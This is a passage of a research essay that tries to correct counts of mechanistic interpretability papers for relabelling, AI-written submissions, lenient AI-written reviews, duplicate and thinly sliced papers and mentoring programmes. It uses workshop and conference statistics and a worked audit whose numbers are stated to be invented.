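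### Fashion or a merging of methods

Researchers may be adopting the label for its prestige while doing the same work as before. Its spread could also mean that two communities that once worked separately have started to use each other's methods, which would make a shared name natural.

Saphra and Wiegreffe provide most of the evidence for the first reading. Charities concerned with risks from advanced AI have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic work, and students want to work on it. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed in 2024 that people who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the shared label hides a division that still leads researchers to duplicate each other's work. They note that researchers from the mechanistic community had begun publishing at general machine learning conferences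 but not at specialised NLP venues.

By 2025 that had begun to change. BlackboxNLP's shared task that year was about locating circuits in language models, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic co-wrote a paper in the proceedings that presents a software library for finding them. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe scattered communities that "increasingly converged under this term" as interest in the internals of networks grew. Saphra and researchers from both traditions co-wrote the survey. They have an interest in describing a single field, but language researchers do now look for circuits, and the mechanistic community uses attribution.

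A study of who cites whom across both communities would help, but none seems to exist. The closest is *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks* (2024), in which Cunningham and Greene mapped explainable AI. They grouped papers into research areas by their citations and calculated how often papers in one area cited papers in another, as a share of all possible citations between them. They then predicted these rates from the similarity of the areas' content and their positions in the network. Some closely related areas cited each other far less than predicted, and certain applications were almost isolated, so explainable AI does not behave like a single community either.

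*Multiplex coupling* (2026) compares keywords with references in 3,488 journal articles that have explainable AI in their titles. Two articles can be neighbours because they share keywords or because they cite the same sources. Only 2.3% of neighbouring pairs were neighbours in both ways, and across random pairs the correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.04. At least in this literature, shared vocabulary is therefore poor evidence that articles build on the same research. Because the collection was selected by title, it probably contains few mechanistic papers, so it can't be used to measure how far the mechanistic and explainable-AI communities overlap.

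The best way to separate the two readings would be to follow everyone who published on probing, saliency or neuron analysis before 2022, and compare each author's papers from before and after they first used the word "mechanistic". If only the wording changed, they probably adopted the label because it was fashionable. If they also began to run causal interventions and cite work from the other community, their methods were merging with that community's. Cunningham and Greene's measure could test the same thing for whole communities, because a merger should raise citations in both directions towards the level that the papers' content predicts.

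The pragmatic turn allows another test. If "mechanistic" loses prestige and authors drop the word but keep the methods and references, that would support the first reading, because people who joined a merged field should have less reason to rename their work.

For language models, the second reading seems more likely to explain researchers' work, and the first to explain some of their terminology. Much less is known about explainable AI outside language research. Under either reading, a keyword count overstates growth while the label is spreading. A merger may well produce new research too, but nobody can tell how much from the label.

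### An audit with invented numbers

An auditor can correct for all of these changes without knowing why authors chose their words. Suppose a collection of conference papers grows from 10,000 papers in year 1 to 18,000 in year 3, and the number that mention "mechanistic interpretability" grows from 100 to 600. That number has grown sixfold, doubling about every nine months.

The auditors first choose a definition, such as "explains a trained network's behaviour by examining its weights or activations", and apply it to the papers from both years. Two people should classify each paper separately, with the authors' names and the word "mechanistic" hidden so that these don't influence the classification.

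They then read all 100 matching papers from year 1 and find that 90 belong. From year 3 they read a random 200 of the 600 and find that 150 belong, which implies 450 in total. Precision has fallen from 90% to 75%.

To estimate recall, they also read a random fifth of each year's papers that do not match the phrase, which is 1,980 papers in year 1 and 3,480 in year 3. They find 42 papers from year 1 and 60 from year 3 that belong in the count. Multiplying by five gives an estimated 210 and 300 missed papers.

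| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that match the phrase | 100 | 600 | 6.0-fold |
| Matching papers that belong | 90 | 450 | 5.0-fold |
| Papers the phrase misses | 210 | 300 | 1.4-fold |
| All papers that belong | 300 | 750 | 2.5-fold |
| Precision | 90% | 75% | – |
| Recall | 30% | 60% | – |

The same correction as a formula, with p for precision and r for recall, is

corrected growth = raw growth × (p₃ / p₁) × (r₁ / r₃) = 6 × (0.75 / 0.90) × (0.30 / 0.60) = 2.5

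The corrected doubling time is about 18 months, twice the raw figure. Of the 500 extra matches, 140 are papers that do not belong in the count, and 225 appear because the phrase came to match a larger share of the field's papers. Growth in the field would have added only the other 135 if the phrase's recall had stayed at 30%.

An audit of only the matching papers would have reduced the estimated growth only from sixfold to fivefold. Relabelling mostly changes recall, so the auditors also have to read papers the search did not find, which is the most time-consuming part. This audit involves 5,760 abstracts, or 96 hours for each coder at a minute per abstract. Sampling more heavily among papers that mention activations, probes or circuits would save time, as long as the auditors weight the results accordingly. A language model could do a first pass if people then checked a sample of its decisions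 from each year.

Sampling error is also considerable, because the correction is based on 42 papers in one year and 60 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected growth is about 2.0-fold to 3.1-fold, which is wide but well below sixfold. Disagreements over borderline papers would widen the range.

The audit also misses work outside its collection, including the early posts on blogs and forums. Mechanistic researchers rarely published in academic venues until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, and some opposed doing so for fear of speeding up dangerous AI capabilities. When they began submitting to conferences, the number of conference papers rose by more than the amount of research did. Correcting for that would require a sample of old forum posts coded the same way.

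If researchers later abandon the phrase, the correction works in the opposite direction. Suppose that in year 5 the search again returns 600 papers and precision is still 75%, but recall has dropped to 40% because many authors now write "pragmatic interpretability" or name only their method. The field would have about 1,125 papers, 50% more than in year 3, even though the keyword count had not changed.

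## Duplicate, thinly sliced and low-effort submissions

An audit like the one described above corrects for changing labels, but it still counts every paper in the field as one unit of research. Some papers repeat another paper, some contain a small part of a project, and some take very little work, so the count can grow faster than the research. In the formula from the first section, repeats raise d, the number of times a count includes each paper. Slicing up projects and writing papers quickly with AI raise w, the number of papers each researcher signs.

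The most detailed evidence on interpretability submissions comes from Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, the programme chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. In 2026 they read hundreds of abstracts between them. Although they are specialists, they often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. They then ran the submissions and reviews from all three editions of the workshop through Pangram, a commercial tool that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage.

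### Solo authors and repeat first authors

They also found, without relying on the detector, that the share of submissions with a single author rose from about 9% in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (about 190). The number of solo papers grew roughly fifteenfold, while the number with several authors grew less than fivefold. The extra solo papers make up about 27% of the workshop's growth over the two years.

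People who were first author on at least two papers in the same edition accounted for about 6% of submissions in 2024 and 19% in 2026. First authors have usually done most of the work on a paper, and one person was first author on six in 2026.

Repeat submissions by the same first author account for little of the growth. In 2026, about 152 of the workshop's 801 papers came from people who were first author on at least two. There were at most 76 such people, so the workshop had at most about 725 different first authors, or about 700 if the repeat authors averaged three papers each. The 2024 edition had nearly 140 first authors, so their number rose about fivefold, while submissions rose 5.6-fold. Most of the additional papers came from people who were first author on only one.

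### Chunks, scores and thresholds

Arditi and colleagues closely followed a method from the NeurIPS 2026 position-paper track, whose chairs had used Pangram to enforce a rule that people must write the text themselves. NeurIPS (2026) explains that Pangram divides a paper into chunks of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its chunks that are flagged. A 3,000-word paper might have ten chunks, and would score 80% if eight were flagged. A paper can score 100% even if people wrote some of its sentences, because Pangram flags whole chunks.

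Reviews are harder to score because they are short. The workshop's chairs scored each written field of a review separately, and a whole review usually had only a few chunks. A review with three chunks can only get a score of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

The chairs used stricter categories to compare papers with reviews. They classified a paper as AI-written if at least 75% of its chunks had high scores, and as human-written if at least 75% had low scores. For reviews, all the chunks had to score high or all had to score low. They excluded papers and reviews that met neither standard.

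Pangram is a language model trained to classify text. According to Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026), in *Seeing in Pangram Space*, it does not rely on a list of telltale phrases. The workshop study used version 3.3.2 throughout. Version 3.3 catches more text from recent language models than 3.2 did, so if the chairs had scored each edition with the version available that year, some of the apparent increase in AI writing would have come from changes in the detector.

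### AI-written papers and reviews at the workshop

By this measure, AI writing became more common from one edition to the next. Over 90% of spotlight papers, the workshop's top tier, had less than a quarter of their chunks flagged. The amount of flagged text rose steadily through the lower tiers and was greatest among the rejected and desk-rejected papers. Single-author papers and those by repeat first authors also had more flagged text than average.

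The desk-rejected papers' high Pangram scores partly reflect how the chairs selected those papers. Before review, the chairs ran one automated check for abstracts with high Pangram scores and another for fabricated references. One of the chairs then looked at every paper that either check flagged. They desk-rejected 59 of the 801 submissions, about 7%, and only for an incomprehensible abstract or egregious fabrication.

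The lower acceptance rate for AI-written papers that reached reviewers is better evidence that many of them were weak, although some reviewers may have just disliked the prose. The 59 desk rejections probably understate the number of low-effort papers, because the chairs removed only the clearest cases and reviewers often complained about having to read the rest.

AI writing also became more common in reviews. Pangram classified almost every review from 2024 as human-written. By 2026, it flagged at least one chunk as AI-written in half of the reviews, and it flagged 17% of reviews in full. The fully flagged reviews gave AI-written papers a higher average recommendation (3.82) than human-written reviews did (3.08).

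That difference could arise if AI-written reviews happened to go to better papers, so the chairs looked at 24 heavily AI-written papers with at least one review of each kind. On these papers, the AI-written reviews gave recommendations 1.38 points higher on average, and higher scores on all four component ratings. The sample is small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Language models may be lenient toward all papers, not just AI-written ones. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, found that reviews at ICLR 2026 gave higher scores the more AI writing they contained, whatever the paper, so general leniency could account for much of the gap. Either explanation makes acceptance counts less reliable for filtering out weak work, because a venue can accept more low-effort papers when more reviewers use language models to write their reviews,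 even if the research hasn't improved.

### Style, effort and truth

Pangram seems to be good at recognising human writing. *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) quotes its developers' claim that it wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts as AI-written and misses 0.34% of AI texts. Outsiders have also tested it on text from before ChatGPT. NeurIPS tested 159 papers from the 2022 FAccT conference, and none scored 50% or more. A teacher's blog post, *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, reports that Pangram rated all 278 older student texts as human-written. Samples of this size cannot rule out an error rate of about 1%, but even that would affect only about eight of the workshop's 801 papers.

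AI text detectors have a poor reputation, partly because earlier ones performed poorly. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* cites a well-known 2023 study that found 14 tools neither accurate nor reliable. Pangram was not among the 14, and a more recent working paper found that it and other commercial detectors do far better.

A high score is less clear evidence of how someone worked. Ronacher observes that people who use a language model as a writing assistant often see their posts score 100%, even though they don't feel that AI wrote them. The chairs of the NeurIPS track tested this by having a model edit, translate or rewrite ten short passages in a dozen ways. Pangram flagged none of the uses the chairs considered permissible, from proofreading to translation, a borderline case. It did flag passages a model had written from a one-sentence plan,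 and AI-written passages a person had lightly edited. When a model finished a passage a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model wrote 20% or less of it.

Ten passages of about 100 words is a small sample, but the results suggest that a high Pangram score usually means a model composed much of the wording. The score does not measure the effort behind the research, since someone could spend six months on experiments and have a model write them up in an evening, or write a careless paper by hand. Pangram also does not check whether the paper's claims are true.

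Fabricated references are a more direct sign of carelessness because they do not depend on style. GPTZero, which sells a rival detector, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS and confirmed 100 invented citations in 51 of them, or about 1% of the papers (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Fortune). Each of the 51 had passed at least three reviewers. The true figure may well be higher, since GPTZero listed only confirmed cases. But an invented reference shows only that the authors did not check their bibliography, and the experiments may still be sound.

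Pangram was involved in most of these studies. Its chief executive provided the credits that paid for the workshop analysis, NeurIPS describes the company as a partner, and Emi works at Pangram. The company benefits if conferences believe they need a detector. The checks on older texts suggest that false accusations are rare, but they cannot show how well Pangram distinguishes heavy editing from outright generation.

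In the workshop study, Arditi and colleagues think that AI tools probably played a significant role in the growth, alongside the natural expansion of a young field, but they do not try to separate the two effects. Doing so would require knowing which papers researchers would have written without AI tools.

### Position papers at NeurIPS and submissions to ICLR

The NeurIPS position-paper track gives some idea of how quickly AI writing can spread. Authors could use AI for copy-editing but not to write the paper, yet 273 of the 969 submissions in 2026 scored 100% for AI-written text. The NeurIPS chairs compared these scores with those of other collections, including the conference's datasets and evaluations track.

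| Collection | Papers scored | At least 50% of chunks flagged | At least 90% | All chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

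The datasets track is probably a better comparison for the workshop than position papers, which contain more argument and fewer experiments than most interpretability papers. In the datasets track, the share of papers with at least half their chunks flagged rose from about 6% to 44% in one year.

Correcting a count by deleting every paper with a high score would be a mistake. In the position-paper track, about 383 papers scored below 50% in 2025 and about 286 in 2026. If the 536 papers scored for 2025 were all that year's submissions, deleting those that scored 50% or higher would turn growth of about 80% into a decline of 25%. Interest in writing position papers is unlikely to have fallen that much, and many people who wrote their own papers in 2025 were probably using a model a year later.

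The results also depend on chunk size. Pangram can flag a 300-word chunk because of a few AI-written sentences, so the chairs repeated the test with chunks of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%. But smaller chunks also make detection harder. Ten papers that the chairs had ChatGPT write all scored 100% with the usual chunks, but with the smaller ones only seven reached 90% and none reached 100%. The share of papers that a model wrote almost entirely is probably between the two results.

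The NeurIPS chairs desk-rejected 178 submissions, or 18%. A score of 90% on the smaller chunks was enough by itself for rejection. For some papers, they accepted a lower score together with other evidence, such as several solo submissions by the same person or a declaration that the authors had not used AI. For another 123 papers, they let authors appeal by producing a version history that showed what they had written before using AI. The 7% and 18% measure different things, because the workshop's chairs looked for incoherence and fabrication, while the NeurIPS chairs enforced a rule about writing.

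AI writing was less common in an earlier analysis of ICLR 2026. In November 2025, Emi scored 19,000 papers and found that 9% had more than half their text flagged. Several hundred appeared to be entirely AI-generated, although ICLR had already removed some others. Pangram classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, while Arditi and colleagues later found 17%. The ICLR analysis predates version 3.3.2 and extracted the text differently, so differences in method may explain part of the gap between ICLR's 9% and the datasets track's 44%.

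### Arguments for AI assistance

Arditi and colleagues write that AI helps people run experiments, find bugs in mathematical arguments, survey the literature and draw clearer figures, and they do not want researchers to give it up. It may be especially useful to authors whose first language is not English, since the field publishes almost entirely in English. A rise in AI-assisted papers from these authors could partly reflect research they were already doing but found hard to write up.

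Conferences have also accepted a good deal of AI use. ICLR lets authors draft papers with a language model if they disclose it. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced plans to let authors get feedback on their drafts from an advanced model before the deadline.

Some research that AI produces with little human help is worth reading. The workshop's chairs cite the OpenAI model that disproved a long-standing conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Interpretability may suit such systems especially well. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls it a "dream problem for research agents" because the experiments run entirely on computers and researchers can test causal claims directly. Tan argues that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. Tan has built a system that checks whether an agent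 followed its plan and whether its results can be reproduced and generalize.

The main counterargument, made by the NeurIPS chairs, is that AI text can be polished and still depart from what its authors meant, which leaves reviewers to find the errors. Arditi and colleagues propose that authors should know what is in their papers and be able to defend it. This is also a sensible test for deciding which papers to count, since an AI-assisted paper that passes it adds to the field even if it took a tenth of the usual work. The number of papers that pass would then be a reasonable guide to the field's results, but a poor guide to the effort behind them.

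### The same paper in several places

Workshops make it easy to submit one paper several times. NeurIPS accepted 102 workshops for December 2026, and many of them adopted its suggested deadline of August 29. An author could send one finished paper to several workshops on the same day, provided their rules allowed it. The paper can usually be published later too. For example, the *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) let authors reuse work from non-archival workshops and preprint servers, but not from archival venues. One study could properly appear on arXiv, at two workshops and in TMLR.

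There is little published data on how often interpretability papers appear more than once. Rigg's list for ICLR 2025 has 12 apparent reposts among its first 97 papers. Algoverse (2025), a programme that mentors students through AI research projects, lists its accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025 by workshop. The list has 63 entries but only 54 distinct titles, because nine papers appear at two workshops each, so counting entries overstates the number of papers by 17%. Of the eight papers at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, two were also at another workshop.

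This list covers only one programme, and other authors may repeat themselves less or more often. The headline gives 60 unique papers instead of 54, possibly because the list was still growing when it was published and did not yet include the other six.

All nine pairs in the list have identical titles once labels such as "Spotlight" and differences in punctuation and capitalization are removed. Requiring identical author lists as well would miss two pairs, because the entries in one give the first two authors in a different order and an entry in the other leaves out an author. A better rule is to treat entries as duplicates if they have identical titles and share at least one author.

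Authors often change a paper's title between the workshop and the conference, so a second step is needed. Software can compare the abstracts of all papers that share an author and rank the pairs by similarity. A person then reads the most similar pairs and decides which describe the same study. Reading a sample of the less similar pairs would show how many duplicates the cut-off misses.

Outsiders can usually check for duplicates only among accepted papers, because most workshops never publish the others. The organisers of two workshops could compare their full lists privately and publish only the overlap. For the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, the most useful comparison would be with ICML 2026, since the workshop invited papers that ICML had already accepted.

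Papers submitted to more than one venue distort the totals mainly when counts from different venues are added together. The workshop's rise from 143 to 801 comes from a single series, in which a paper is counted once even if it was also submitted to another workshop.

### Variants and slices

Some authors submit several versions of a paper to the same venue, which inflates even a single venue's submission count. In 2025, ICLR reported possible cases of authors submitting slightly different versions of one paper without citing the others, but it did not publish the number of cases. Language models make this easier because they can paraphrase a whole manuscript in minutes.

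Slicing is harder to define. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "thinly sliced contributions" for large numbers of papers with small variations on the same theme. In interpretability, a team could run the same probe on five language models and write five short papers instead of one. But several papers from one project can be reasonable. A doctoral student might build a new tool, use it to study how models do arithmetic, and then discover a flaw in the tool, and each step could deserve its own paper.

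Title matching will miss slices and most paraphrased variants. Comparing abstracts by the same authors should find many of the variants, because the claims stay the same when the wording changes. To find slices, someone has to read the papers and check whether each contains a result that the others don't. This would be manageable for the workshop, where about 152 papers came from repeat first authors in 2026. If a third of those were slices or variants, removing them would reduce the total by about 50, or 6%.

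### Mentoring programmes

Programmes that guide students through their first papers now produce many papers. Algoverse reported that its papers at NeurIPS rose from 7 in 2024 to 60 in 2025, with 230 student authors. The listed papers were at workshops. The Guardian covered the programme critically. A LessWrong commenter also criticised it in *If one program gives off feelings, shouldn't be the whole provider be*, calling it "pay-to-play" and comparing it to the college admissions industry. The commenter counted 10 papers co-authored by Algoverse's founder among the 223 at one NeurIPS 2025 workshop.

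The founder, Zhu, replied that the tuition pays for mentoring and computing, that poorer students can get substantial financial aid, and that a separate fellowship in AI safety is free. Many of the students have no realistic chance of joining a university laboratory. Zhu considers the Guardian's account misleading, and says that Algoverse's papers are held to the same standard as everyone else's and are a "rounding error" in the growth of submissions. Zhu would welcome higher standards at workshops and conferences.

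The figures support Zhu on overall growth, but less so for individual workshops. Ten papers out of 223 is more than 4%. Algoverse's eight papers at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop were 2.5% of the 320 submissions in 2025, and its share was larger if the workshop rejected other Algoverse papers. That share is noticeable but far too small to explain why submissions more than doubled in 2024–25 and again in 2025–26.

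These programmes may still affect the mix of subjects. According to Zhu, Algoverse often steers students with a broad interest in AI towards interpretability and other safety work. The students are real newcomers, so a count of active researchers should include them in the year they publish. Some will leave the field once they have applied to university. Checking how many of the 230 names appear on another paper two years later would show how much lasting growth the programmes bring.

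### Quotas, citation rules and public names

ICML allows related papers but has made them harder to hide. Agarwal and colleagues explain that ICML 2026 treats all of an author's submissions as prior work for one another. Related papers must cite and discuss each other, and authors must give reviewers copies. If authors break the rule, ICML may reject all their submissions, including those written with other people. A professor who coauthors a student's thinly sliced papers could have every submission from the laboratory rejected, even without knowing about the violation.

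Other conferences limit how many papers each author can submit. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) lists caps of 7 to 25 at venues including CVPR, AAAI and KDD. These caps are too loose to address the pattern at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, where no one was first author on more than six papers.

TMLR's limit is stricter and depends on the number of co-authors. The journal introduced it after single-author papers rose 13-fold in one year. It builds on a rule from Shah, in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make*, which gives each researcher a budget and charges every author of a paper with k authors

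cost = 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

A solo paper counts as 1 toward an author's yearly limit. For nine authors the sum is 2.83, so the paper counts as about 0.35 for each of them. A limit of 2 would therefore allow two solo papers a year or five papers with nine authors each. If each paper were instead divided equally among its nine authors, the same limit would allow 18 papers, and people could evade it by adding co-authors who had done very little. TMLR adopted a more generous version that allows two solo papers or nine papers with nine authors each. Active reviewers and editors get twice as much.

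In 2027, ICLR will let each author submit at most one paper on which no author is qualified to review for the conference. ICLR explains that much of the recent rise in submissions across machine learning comes from such papers. This description fits both students and paper mills, so it does not show how much of the rise is worthwhile research.

These limits will affect future counts. A quota on solo papers encourages people to work together or to add names, which lowers the number of papers per researcher. A limit at ICLR may also lead researchers to submit papers to workshops without one, so submissions to those workshops could rise because of ICLR's rule.

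Arditi and colleagues favour making every submission, including rejected ones, public under its authors' names after review. They also suggest publishing the results of automated checks, so that people who repeatedly submit careless work become known for it. One reader objected that most of the authors responsible don't care about their reputation. ICLR gives that objection some support, since it has always revealed the names on rejected papers and still received several hundred submissions in 2026 that appeared to be fully AI-generated. The policy may have deterred others. Someone could test this by scoring submissions to ICLR and to conferences that reveal only the names on accepted papers in the same way, then comparing the results.

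Publishing AI-detection scores beside people's names would be riskier than publishing the papers. A reader could easily take a score of 100% as proof of misconduct, even though the author may have done the research carefully and used a model to write it up. In 2026, ICLR used detectors only to choose which papers its area chairs should examine, and it acted only when the chairs found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

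## How much growth remains after correction

Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026. Some of these papers may not reflect growth in the field, and the organisers have published enough detail to test how much of the rise depends on them. The simplest test is to exclude one kind of paper from both years and recalculate the increase.

Without solo papers (13 in 2024 and 192 in 2026), the workshop grew 4.7-fold, from 130 papers to 609, instead of 5.6-fold. Leaving out every paper by a repeat first author instead removes about 9 papers from 2024 and 152 from 2026. The table also includes two corrections that apply only to 2026. One removes the 59 desk rejections, and the other removes papers that ICML had already accepted, roughly 150 at most, because the 2024 rules would have excluded them.

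| Papers left out | 2024 | 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 143 | 801 | 5.6-fold | 9.4 months |
| Solo papers | 130 | 609 | 4.7-fold | 10.5 months |
| All papers by repeat first authors | 134 | 649 | 4.8-fold | 10.2 months |
| Desk rejections (2026 only) | 143 | 742 | 5.2-fold | 9.8 months |
| Papers already accepted at ICML (upper estimate) | 143 | 651 | 4.6-fold | 10.7 months |

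The correction removes desk rejections from the 2026 count but not from the 2024 count, because nobody has published the number for 2024. If the organisers desk-rejected ten papers that year, growth without desk rejections would be 742 / 133, or 5.6-fold, the same as before the correction. The number was probably lower than ten, at least for the faults the chairs looked for in 2026, since incoherent AI-written abstracts and invented references were much rarer in 2024.

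### Why the corrections cannot be multiplied

Leaving out solo papers reduces the growth factor by 16%, leaving out repeat first authors by 14%, and leaving out desk rejections by 7%. Applying all three reductions in turn gives about 3.7-fold growth, but this assumes that the three groups overlap no more than chance would predict, and they almost certainly overlap more. Someone who submits three solo papers is also the first author of all three, so the same papers appear in both groups. The desk-rejected papers probably include many of them too, because both groups had more AI-written text than average, which is one of the things the chairs screened for.

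The published percentages limit how much growth could remain after all three cuts. If every desk-rejected paper and every paper by a repeat first author was also a solo paper, the cuts would remove only the 192 solo papers from 2026. If no paper belonged to two groups, they would remove 192 + 152 + 59 = 403 and leave 398. Applying the same cuts to 2024 gives growth of 4.7-fold with complete overlap and 3.3-fold with none. The real overlap is probably greater than chance, so the combined figure should be between 3.7-fold, the figure for chance overlap, and 4.7-fold.

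Papers already accepted at ICML had passed a full review, so few of them are likely to be among the desk rejections. Subtracting all 150 ICML papers from the 457 papers that would remain in 2026 with chance overlap leaves 307, compared with 122 in 2024. That would be 2.5-fold growth, with a doubling time of about 17 months.

That figure underestimates the field's growth, because a doctoral student's solo paper may be good and a researcher's second good paper adds to the field's output. A less strict correction for repeat submissions counts one paper per first author, which gives about fivefold growth.

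### Submissions to ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR

Another approach is to compare the workshop with the conference that hosts it. Sources differ slightly on how many submissions ICML received in 2024. ICML (2024) reported "over 2600" accepted papers and an acceptance rate of 27.5%, which implies roughly 9,490 submissions. A forum post, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, gives 9,473, while Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* gives 9,653. Desk rejections probably explain the difference. The forum post quotes an official email that put the 2025 total, excluding desk-rejected papers, at 12,107, up 28% from 2024. That increase fits the lower figure for 2024.

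| Conference | Submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 9,473 | 2,610 |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,672 | 3,703 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | – | 7,896 |

The 2026 figures for ICML come from ICML (2026), whose total probably includes desk rejections. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers among their authors had broken the rules on AI use. Including or excluding these papers makes little difference here.

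The stage at which someone counts papers matters more at ICLR. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, but authors withdrew 5,042 of them and the organisers desk-rejected 779. The 5,355 accepted papers are 27% of the valid submissions and 39% of the 13,763 that received a decision. Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics* (2026), which is also the source for the 2025 total, counts 19,814 submissions for 2026, 70% more than in 2025.

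NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 9,467 submissions for 2020 and 21,575 for 2025. NeurIPS does not seem to have published a total for 2026. Sokolov and Kogan's *NeurIPS 2026* (2026) counts 7,896 accepted papers in the main track, which would mean about 32,000 submissions if the acceptance rate stayed at 24.5%.

### The workshop's share of its host

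The workshop received 1.5% as many submissions as its host conference in 2024 (143 / 9,473), 1.5% in 2025 (320 / 21,575) and 3.2% in 2026 (801 / 24,661). Between the two ICML editions, in 2024 and 2026, this share grew 2.15-fold, while ICML's own submissions grew 2.6-fold. ICML's growth therefore accounts for a little over half of the workshop's growth on a logarithmic scale.

The share stays flat until 2025 and then doubles because the workshop changed hosts. NeurIPS received 78% more submissions than ICML in 2025, but the number of people studying the internals of neural networks did not depend on which conference hosted the workshop. Dividing all three totals by ICML's submissions for the same year gives 1.5%, 2.6% and 3.2%, with most of the rise in the first interval.

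The 2.6% is too high, though. The ICML 2025 deadline was months before the workshop's August deadline, and ICML was growing so fast that a total closer to August would have been considerably larger. The 2025 figure should probably be around 2%, which would make the rise fairly steady. Comparing 2024 with 2026 avoids this problem because both workshops were at ICML and had May deadlines.

A rising share means that the workshop grew faster than ICML, but it doesn't measure how fast interpretability grew, because dividing by ICML's total also removes real growth. If the numbers of interpretability researchers and other machine learning researchers both doubled, the share would stay the same even though the interpretability field was twice as large.

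ICML's total is also an imperfect comparison, because a workshop submission can be much shorter than a conference paper and can be under review elsewhere. Total submissions to the other ICML workshops would be a better denominator, since those papers have more similar formats and incentives, but ICML does not publish that figure. The number of workshops rose from 30 to 44, so the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop competed with more workshops for papers in 2026.

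### If AI tools inflated every venue

Dividing by the host's total can remove inflation from AI-written papers, but only to the extent that the workshop and the conference share it. Let m be the factor by which AI tools raised the workshop's submissions between 2024 and 2026, and h the factor for ICML. Without AI tools, growth in the share would have been

2.15 × h / m

If m and h are equal, they cancel, and the workshop still doubled its share.

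ICML's submission history gives a rough idea of h. Submissions rose by 2% in 2022, 16% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 28% in 2025, then doubled in 2026. If they had risen by 28% again in 2026, ICML would have received about 15,500 papers. It received 1.6 times that. If AI tools caused the whole excess and had the same effect on the workshop, the workshop would have received about 500 submissions without them, which is still 3.5 times as many as in 2024.

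AI tools may not have caused all of ICML's jump, and they may also have contributed to earlier rises. ICLR notes that much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI systems could do a substantive part of the work. Its own submissions grew by 70% for 2026, and *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that 61% of that year's papers contained at most 10% AI-generated text. Some of those authors will still have used AI to run experiments or write code, which text detectors don't measure.

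AI tools probably inflated submissions to the workshop more than submissions to its host conference. A four-page paper is easier to generate than a full one, and an author loses little if a non-archival workshop rejects it. Tan's argument that interpretability suits research agents is another reason, although it applies to much other machine learning too. ICLR's explanation of its new limits on submissions refers to a post by the chairs of the Conference on Language Modeling about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability".

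About 20% of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference, and about 15% of those had a single author. Solo papers from this group were therefore only about 3% of all ICLR submissions, while solo papers of every kind were 24% of the workshop's. The figures are not fully comparable because the ICLR figure excludes solo papers by qualified reviewers, but those would have to be very common to close the gap.

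Without solo papers, the workshop's total was 1.4% of ICML's submissions in 2024 and 2.5% in 2026, a 1.8-fold rise. This probably understates the relative growth slightly, because ICML's total still includes solo papers. Under the harshest correction, which leaves 122 workshop papers in 2024 and 307 in 2026, the share stays at about 1.3%, so the workshop grew at about the same rate as ICML.

For AI tools alone to explain the doubled share, m would have to be 2.15 times h. With h at 1.6, about 570 of the 801 submissions would exist only because of AI tools, which seems too many. The workshop accepted about 350 papers if the reported 44% acceptance rate is right, so even if it accepted all of the other 230 or so submissions, more than 100 accepted papers would not have been written without AI. That is possible, because an AI-assisted paper can be good, but those papers would then add to the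 field's results.

### Authors, acceptances and attendance

The number of authors is harder to inflate than the number of papers, because each additional author must be a different person. The roughly fivefold growth in first authors is therefore some of the best evidence that the workshop attracted many more people. Some of them may have already worked on interpretability in 2024 and sent their papers elsewhere, so the growth does not show that they were all new to the subject.

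The organisers have not published the number of distinct authors, including co-authors. It probably grew a little more slowly than the number of papers because solo papers became more common. If every multi-author paper had five authors in both years, the papers would list a total of 663 names in 2024 and 3,237 in 2026, a 4.9-fold rise. Many people will appear more than once in those totals.

Author counts may also become less reliable. ICLR acknowledges that its new limit on papers without a qualified reviewer gives established researchers a reason to add their names to papers they did not work on. A newcomer's second paper could then list an author who contributed nothing.

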